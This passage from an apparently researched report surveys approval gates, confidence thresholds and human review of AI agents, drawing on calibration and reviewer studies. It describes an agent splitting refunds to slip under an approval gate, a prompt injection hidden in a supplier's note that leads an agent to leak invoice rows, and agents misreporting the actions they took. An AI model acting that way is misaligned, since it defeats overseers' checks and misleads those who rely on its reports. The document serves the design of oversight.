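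An agent could also get around a gate by splitting a payment. If refunds above $500 need approval, three credits of $210 pay out $630 without review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by tying approval to the ability to pay out value, whichever tool the agent uses. Credits and account changes worth money then trigger the same gate as refunds. Requiring approval for every payment, however small, would overload the reviewers, and the paper warns that too much escalation makes customer support worse. The refund company could instead total the agent's payments to each customer and escalate when the total passes $500.

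Standing approvals cause a similar problem. A reviewer may approve a pattern once, and matching actions then proceed without review. AWS advises making each approval revocable and limiting it to a specific command, set of values or resource. A standing approval for all refunds would remove the reviewer entirely, while one for replacement filters under $20 would be reasonable.

### Combining confidence with gates

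The main argument for a confidence threshold is that it directs reviewers to doubtful cases. Most of the refund company's requests are small and easy to decide, and a gate based on amount would miss a suspicious $90 claim while escalating a straightforward $620 one. A confidence threshold also covers wrongful refusals, which a gate on payments misses because no money leaves the company when the agent turns down a valid claim.

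Gates do not rely on the agent's estimate of its own confidence. An agent fooled by a forged photograph may report high confidence in a $620 refund, but a $500 gate still stops it. Gates are also easier to explain to staff and to test, since a tester can submit a $501 refund and see whether it is stopped.

Many designs use both methods because the two miss different errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule in which an agent escalates if any one of three conditions holds: its confidence is below the threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action's cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. High confidence therefore cannot cancel a review that a gate requires.

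HiveMQ's product can work this way, since low confidence moves an action to a stricter level of approval. But its customers can also write a condition that triggers an approval request for a particular action only when confidence is below 0.85. Whether anyone checks that action then depends on the agent's own confidence score. This reduces the number of requests, but it would be a poor choice for an action that is dangerous even when the agent reports high confidence.

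Liu and Du tested a design that combines fixed rules with a confidence threshold on 1,512 simulated decisions about quotes. The fixed rules sent 643 of them (42.5%) to a manager because the profit margin was too thin or the discount too large. Of the other 869, the system passed 295 (19.5% of the total) to a salesperson because its confidence was too low, and decided 574 (38.0%) itself. In 53 of those 574, its decision was to involve the manager, so 521 decisions, about a third of the total, were made without human involvement.

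The fixed rules missed 49 quotes whose margins would fall below the company's minimum at the next day's costs. The models sent 11 of these to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. They also sent the manager 90 needless escalations. This is decent evidence that confidence scores can find risks that fixed rules miss, but the test was a simulation and did not measure how well salespeople would have handled the 23 quotes sent to them.

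Liu and Du had a slower model reconsider uncertain cases before any went to a person, but it settled only 1.5% of the decisions about committing to a quote. They conclude that a company could skip this step and use the slower model only for writing to customers and managers.

A company launching a new agent has no past scores for calculating a threshold. CHAP offers three modes for this. In shadow mode, the system records the agent's output without using it. In trial mode, a person reviews every result, and in production mode, the company's policy determines which ones need review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability. A few weeks of full review would also give the refund company the checked cases it needs to measure calibration.

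### When nobody answers

An escalated refund can wait indefinitely if the only reviewer is unavailable. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

In HiveMQ, by contrast, if nobody answers within five minutes, the agent by default carries out the action as if a person had approved it. HiveMQ recommends changing this setting to "reject" for high-impact actions. For agents that run overnight, it suggests a short time limit followed by automatic approval as one option, but only for actions where that is acceptable.

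In the refund company's first example, 60 of the 200 escalated requests contained errors. If 50 of those 200 arrived at night and the system approved them automatically, about 15 errors would take effect, costing $1,500. The escalation rate would still be 20%, and a poorly designed log might list all 50 simply as approved. The log should therefore show whether a person approved each request or it was approved by timeout.

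Blocking an agent's action can also do harm. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running, possibly turning out faulty goods. The safe default depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. A refund can usually wait until morning, but waiting to block a stolen credit card gives the thief more time to use it.

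CHAP has a separate mechanism for small questions during a task. The agent offers a few possible answers, a deadline, and a default to use if nobody replies. This suits a choice between a refund and a replacement, provided the company could easily reverse the default.

### The 80–90% rule

Vendors offer ready-made thresholds. Wells (2025), in *How to Build Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Production AI Agents*, recommends a threshold of 80–90% and an escalation rate of 10–15%. The article, published by Galileo, a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, also suggests 80–85% for routine customer service, 90–95% for finance and at least 95% for healthcare. Wells gives no data or source for these figures.

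With calibrated scores and a perfect reviewer, each threshold is optimal at only one ratio of error cost to review cost.

| Threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews | Cost of an error if a review costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | $20 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | $27 |
| 0.90 | 10 | $40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | $80 |
| 0.96 | 25 | $100 |

A threshold of 85% is therefore right only if making an error is about 6.7 times as bad as asking for a review. In healthcare, a 95% threshold would imply that an error is 20 times as bad. That ratio may be reasonable for a misfiled appointment, but it is far too low for a missed cancer.

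The refund company could follow Wells's advice exactly and still spend more than it needs to. With the improved agent from the previous section, a threshold of 0.85 escalates the 100 requests scored 0.70, which is 10% of the total. Assuming a perfect reviewer, this threshold costs $2,300 a day, compared with $1,900 for a threshold of 0.96.

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the company's best threshold is 0.86, so 0.85 would be close to optimal. That would be luck, because Wells's advice doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy or the actual costs of errors and reviews.

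The recommended escalation rate is better justified, because reviewers can handle only so many cases. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that a rate does not define a policy until someone translates it into an expected number of human cases. A rate of 10–15% means 100 to 150 reviews a day for the refund company and at least 10,000 for a company with 100,000 requests.

Wells recommends starting with a threshold of 90–95% and adjusting it until the escalation rate reaches 10–15%. This could backfire if the agent gets worse. More of its decisions would then score below the threshold, and the company would lower the threshold to keep the rate steady, just when it needed more reviews.

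Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 alone answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To meet a 76% target with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A review rate of 10–15% would have been too low for either.

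A low escalation rate can mean that the rule finds few of the agent's errors. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 possible frauds and got 39 right. The researchers tried a rule that escalated a case when the agent contradicted a separate fraud classifier whose score was far from the middle of its range. The rule sent two cases (3.3%) to a person, and the agent was wrong in both. But the agent was also wrong in 19 of the 58 cases that nobody would have reviewed.

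Chatrath and colleagues propose using an organisation's own data instead of such rules of thumb. The organisation first sets a target for how reliable the agent and its reviewers must be together. It then uses one set of past cases to find the cheapest policy that meets this target, and tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it.

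## Experiments on whether agents know when they are wrong

An escalation threshold stops an error only if the agent gives that decision a low confidence score. Several teams have tested whether language models do this, and the results depend heavily on the task. On a single multiple-choice decision, a model's scores can be accurate enough to use. On long programming tasks, three leading models tested in early 2026 gave their failures almost the same scores as their successes.

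### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 100 along with its decision. This stated confidence is available from any model, but the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the model's actual success rate.

Before writing each token, a small unit of text, a language model computes a probability for every candidate. If the refund agent must answer with a single token, A for paying and B for refusing, the probability of A can serve as the score for paying. For longer outputs, a developer can use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates. Shaikh points out that many suppliers return these probabilities only after the model has finished, or not at all, so a company may have to run its own model to use them.

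A company can measure an agent's confidence without access to the model's probabilities by running the same request several times and checking how often the answers agree. If the agent pays in nine of ten runs, the score for paying is 0.9. When the answers are free text, a program first has to group them by meaning. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and if the model misreads a receipt the same way every time, the score will be high even though the answer is wrong.

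A developer can also train a separate estimator that uses signals such as token probabilities to predict whether the agent will be right. Training it requires a stock of past cases with known outcomes.

Researchers studied whether models know when they are wrong long before language models became agents. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often poorly calibrated. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which uses a single factor, fitted to cases with known answers, to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly, and Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that the confidence models stated in words tended to be too high. These studies covered single predictions and answers, so they give little idea of how well an agent can judge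 its work on a task with dozens of steps.

### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from perfect calibration. An analyst sorts the decisions into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and finds the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct decisions. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin.

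AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right decision scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the decisions an agent keeps (risk) against the share of decisions it keeps (coverage). The agent keeps the decisions it scores highest, so if the scores rank decisions well, risk falls quickly as coverage decreases.

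An agent can be well calibrated but poor at ranking its right decisions above its wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose two refund agents each decide 100 requests and get 80 right. Agent A gives 50 requests a confidence score of 0.82 and gets 41 right, and gives the other 50 a score of 0.78 and gets 39 right. Agent B gives 80 requests a score of 0.99 and gets 78 right, and gives the other 20 a score of 0.97 and gets only 2 right.

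| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.186 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Error rate if the agent keeps all requests | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate if it keeps the top-scored half | 18% | 2.5% |

With the refund company's threshold of 0.96 and a perfect reviewer, agent A escalates everything, at a cost of $400. Agent B escalates nothing and makes 20 errors, at a cost of $2,000. If the company checks some of agent B's decisions and raises the threshold to 0.98, agent B escalates 20 requests and misses 2 errors, for a total cost of $280. No threshold reduces agent A's cost below $400. A company can correct poor calibration by checking a sample of cases, but poor ranking requires a better score.

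Liu and Du used their simulated price quotes to compare a model's token probabilities with its stated confidence. The model chose between committing to a quote, committing with conditions and holding back, and each option was a single token. The token probabilities had an ECE of 0.016, against 0.125 for stated confidence. They also ranked errors better, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.092 against 0.152, where lower is better. Temperature scaling did not improve results on this question, but it halved the ECE on the question of whether to involve a manager, from 0.032 to 0.016.

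Adding eight similar past cases and their outcomes to the prompt also improved the ranking, raising the AUROC for spotting quotes that needed a manager from 0.631 to 0.782. These figures exclude quotes that the fixed rules had already escalated.

Token probabilities were a much less reliable guide to errors in the same system's slower model, which reasoned in text before choosing an option. Liu and Du had to set its threshold at 0.997 to meet the same 10% error target. Since they chose the lowest threshold that met the target, more than a tenth of its answers with a probability of at least 0.99 must have been wrong on the cases used to set the threshold. A company should therefore not assume that one model's token probabilities are calibrated just because another's were. The good results also came from favourable conditions, since ordinary code did all the arithmetic and the test and tuning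 quotes came from the same simulation.

### Choosing to act or escalate

Some companies let the model decide when to escalate, telling it to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make that choice, using five datasets of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The fifth dataset, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, was an additional check.

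Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then gave a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and had to choose between "implement" and "escalate". The researchers drew 250 cases for each condition, or 50 where the models reasoned at length.

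Every model escalated less often when the hint gave a higher accuracy, but overall escalation rates differed greatly between models. For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table gives each threshold as a cost ratio, calculated with the formula for a perfect reviewer.

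| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stayed above 50% escalation even for cases that the hint described as certain. The prompts did not say how bad an error was relative to a review, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, while GPT-5-nano, from the same supplier, behaved as if it were eleven times as bad. A company that switched between these models without specifying how much worse it considers an error could see its escalation rate change sharply, even if its rules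 stayed the same.

The researchers then removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint gave an accuracy of 85%, they inferred that its own estimate was 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The measure is indirect because the models never gave a number, and some of the escalation curves were erratic.

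On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments, so no single adjustment to the threshold could have corrected both errors. A model's confidence also did not predict how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but still escalated most cases.

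On the self-driving dilemmas, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct two models' behaviour. They told the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, so the models should escalate when their chance of being right is below 75%. They varied how much the models reasoned before choosing. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice.

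| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained all the information needed for the calculation.

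Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost in 100% of cases on almost every test, including the film dataset, which was not in its training data.

Without the hint, that figure dropped to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still applied the calculation it had learned in fine-tuning, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm when errors were heavily penalized, because almost any estimate led to escalation. At a cost ratio of four, where the answer depends on the exact accuracy, only 48–68% of its choices were right.

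Deployed agents seldom receive such hints. The experiment also covered only single decisions with two possible answers, and none of the eight models was at the frontier in 2026, so the exact thresholds are little help to a company with a newer agent. The variation within model families is more useful, because it means that a company cannot use a model's supplier or size to predict how readily the model will escalate.

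### Predicting success on long tasks

An agent that fixes software may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with a simpler case, asking models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

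They then offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks selected so that each model could solve about half. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept only about half the contracts, and made a profit. It had become more cautious overall, as if someone had raised a threshold, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates of success, so their losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

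In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software problems and estimated their chance of success after each tool call. Only four of the ten were significantly better at ranking the problems by chance of success at the end than at the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

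In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on harder problems, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but not run it. In one version, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

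| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

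The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.70 or higher, so escalating only tasks with estimates below 0.70 would have missed most failures. The differences in ranking ability are less certain because there were only 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the AUROC of estimates made after the work had a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which includes 0.50, the value for no ranking ability.

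GPT-5.2-Codex is a real example of good calibration with poor ranking. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and the model's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The conversion does not change the order of the scores, so AUROC stayed at 0.58. Calibrated scores that rank this poorly must be close to the average success rate of 35%. A threshold of 0.96 would therefore send practically every task to a person, and the company would gain nothing from the scores.

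Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so a simple correction could have done the same. The other two models' estimates fell further on failures, which would help a threshold separate the two, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. That is still cheap compared with a human review, so the method may be worth trying even for a small improvement.

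Agreement among different models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success usually fell as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three-quarters of the way through. The decline was almost the same on tasks it went on to solve and tasks it failed. A fixed threshold would therefore have escalated more and more cases as the work went on, whether or not the agent was going to succeed. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models' estimates rose instead. The two teams used different models, tasks and prompts, so a company cannot assume either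 pattern. If it checks confidence at several points in a task, it needs to measure calibration at each of them.

### Estimators trained on outcomes

These coding models gave estimates without being trained to do so. Shaikh instead trained an estimator for the pair of programming models described earlier, in which a weak model can hand tasks to a stronger one. The estimator used running averages of entropy, the probability of the chosen token, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. It reached an AUROC of 0.758 on tasks left out of its training.

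Averaging over the whole output was important because, between about 25% and 55% of the way through, the signals from individual steps stopped separating successes from failures and briefly pointed the wrong way. They suggested high confidence in some wrong programs and low confidence in some hard but correct ones. The running estimate held steady during this period, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of the output to 0.76 at the end.

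With a threshold of 0.5, the weak model handed 37% of its tasks to the strong model, on average 29% of the way through. Together they solved 74.7% of the 257 tasks, compared with 62.3% for the weak model alone and 80.9% for the strong model alone. About 95 handovers led to about 32 more correct programs than the weak model produced alone. Perfect handovers could have raised the total only to 83.3%, because both models failed the remaining tasks.

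To reach about 75% accuracy, a system that always let the weak model finish before deciding whether to hand over to the strong model generated 41% more tokens than the weak model alone. A system that handed over early generated 2% fewer than the weak model alone. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the strong model has almost five times as many parameters, so it understates the compute needed for handing over.

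Shaikh published three predictions before the experiment, and two held up. Early handover beat handover after completion at equal cost, and the ranking improved as the weak model wrote more. The third was that the method's advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, but Shaikh did not test it on real models. The experiment covered one set of short programming tasks and one pair of small models, and the strong model took the place of a human reviewer.

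*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained the agent itself to give better estimates. The small model Qwen2.5-7B played text-based household games and stated with each action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Training rewarded estimates that were close to the final outcome, as measured by the Brier score. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the method, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 20%.

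Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. But its ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%.

Hathidara then compared several attempts at the same task. After training, the agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. On a second set of games, it did improve at telling attempts apart during the first few steps. Such a score could help a company decide at the start which tasks to give to people. It would be less useful for noticing that an agent has gone wrong halfway through a task it can normally do.

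The length of an attempt can also make a confidence score look better than it is. Hathidara built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output, and tested it on recorded attempts from three environments. It reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 and did better than the trained confidence scores in two of the environments. A supplier's single AUROC for all the steps of long tasks may therefore show little more than that late steps tend to belong to failing attempts. Comparing attempts at the same step would rule this out.

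### Asking for missing information

An agent may also be wrong because it wasn't told something it needed to know. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent's actions. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent and manages its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it completed the task and kept to the constraints.

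| Instructions | Completed | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This is optimistic because it assumes that one question would have given the agent all the missing information.

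Agents that were not given a goal often stopped or asked. Agents that were not given the constraints finished as many tasks as before, but in almost every run they broke rules they had never seen. When the constraints were only ambiguous, agents still broke them in more than half the runs. They rarely asked in either case. If the refund company forgot to tell its agent that sale items are not refundable, the agent could be 99% sure of a refund and wrong. An action gate on sale items would catch that error, but no confidence threshold would.

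The harness, which is the software that runs the model, affected how often agents asked for help. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs with three of the four harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. A company that moves a model to a different harness should expect the model to ask for help more or less often.

Agents that ask more questions do not always succeed more often. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved 69% within three attempts without the tool and 91% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% and gained nothing from the tool. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions in every set of tasks, but on a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question while asking in only 18% of trials.

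The newest models still rarely ask for clarification, and often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements. At the refund company, reviewers would spend much of their time repeating information that customers had already given the agent.

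Users' answers can also hurt an agent's performance. In the same benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and those cases scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Explicit instructions affected whether agents asked questions much more than the agents' own doubts did. When a task involved taking an action and the user asked to review it first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. When the user told them to go ahead, they asked in 16%.

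## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the errors

The number of errors an escalation threshold prevents depends partly on q, the chance that the reviewer gets an escalated case right. In three experiments from 2026, people supervising agents missed between about a quarter and three-fifths of the errors.

### Accuracy on escalated cases

Shaikh's stronger model did worse on the tasks the weaker one had failed, and human reviewers may show a similar drop. An agent tends to give low scores to requests with blurred photographs, missing receipts or contradictory accounts, and people find these hard too. Suppose a reviewer is right about 99% of the 700 requests the refund agent would keep, but only 80% of the 300 it would escalate. That reviewer would score about 93% on a random sample. Using that figure, the company would set its threshold at 0.89, but the reviewer's accuracy on escalated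 requests justifies only 0.76.

But human reviewers can sometimes get information that a second model can't, by phoning the customer or asking the warehouse. When this resolves a case, q could be higher than it is on ordinary cases.

### People supervising agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent error that the checks did not detect. Although the researchers warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%).

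Most of the misses came from people who did some checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. In 35 of those 40, they produced evidence that exposed the error. They recognised the error in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more in other ways.

One task shows why general checking was not enough. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

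Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, so a company cannot rely on its reviewers' confidence to decide which reviews need a second look. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the repair itself must account for some of the difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did.

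Approving a proposed action is closer to what the refund company's reviewers do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows where the file came from can see the problem.

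Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions denied | Correct decisions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 68.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 80.8% | 33.2 s |

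Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them in time order and the other stated their combined effect in a sentence or two. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the interface that stated the effect (95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher). For violations that depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each interface.

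Denials of harmless actions could harm the refund company more than missed errors. A threshold of 0.96 escalates 300 requests, 42 of which the agent got wrong. If the company's reviewers performed like the best group in the table, they would miss 10 of those errors and overturn 37 correct decisions. That would leave 47 wrong decisions, five more than with no review. On the 100 requests scored 0.70, the same reviewers would cut wrong decisions from 30 to 17. People probably deny fewer actions when most of what they see is harmless, so this calculation may exaggerate the damage. But reviewers who are more willing to approve will also let more errors through.

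A summary of an agent's work can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

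The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the designs, so the design may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

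The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their confidence in those mistakes was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

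Reviewers can also go wrong by trusting the agent's account of what it did. In a study of eight people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. For example, the agent reported clicking on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A refund reviewer should therefore see the amount and account in the payment request itself, not only the agent's description of them.

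People may be most useful for catching errors that software is bad at finding. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a person and a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. Although these are records of three cases rather than a controlled trial, the same division of work seems sensible for refunds. A program can check the arithmetic while the reviewer judges whether the customer's story is plausible.

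### Following wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, in which people act on wrong advice or overlook problems that the system has not flagged. With an escalation threshold, the first happens when a reviewer approves a mistaken refund that the agent recommended, and the second when staff assume that any request the agent did not escalate is fine.

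Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the results of a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw an AI system's suggested rating for each case, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

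The source of the advice may matter less than its quality. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it had. Replacing the agent's recommendation with a colleague's would therefore not stop wrong advice from misleading reviewers.

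*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point responded to AI advice. The public followed wrong advice 143 times (9.0%) and the cadets 20 times (3.9%), but the cadets were no more likely to follow correct advice. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference.

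The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals doing their own work. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. But Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts on a familiar task, so a company should not assume that its experienced staff are immune.

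Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee an improvement, so a company should compare its reviewers' final decisions with what the agent would have done on the same escalated cases.

### Whether to show the agent's answer first

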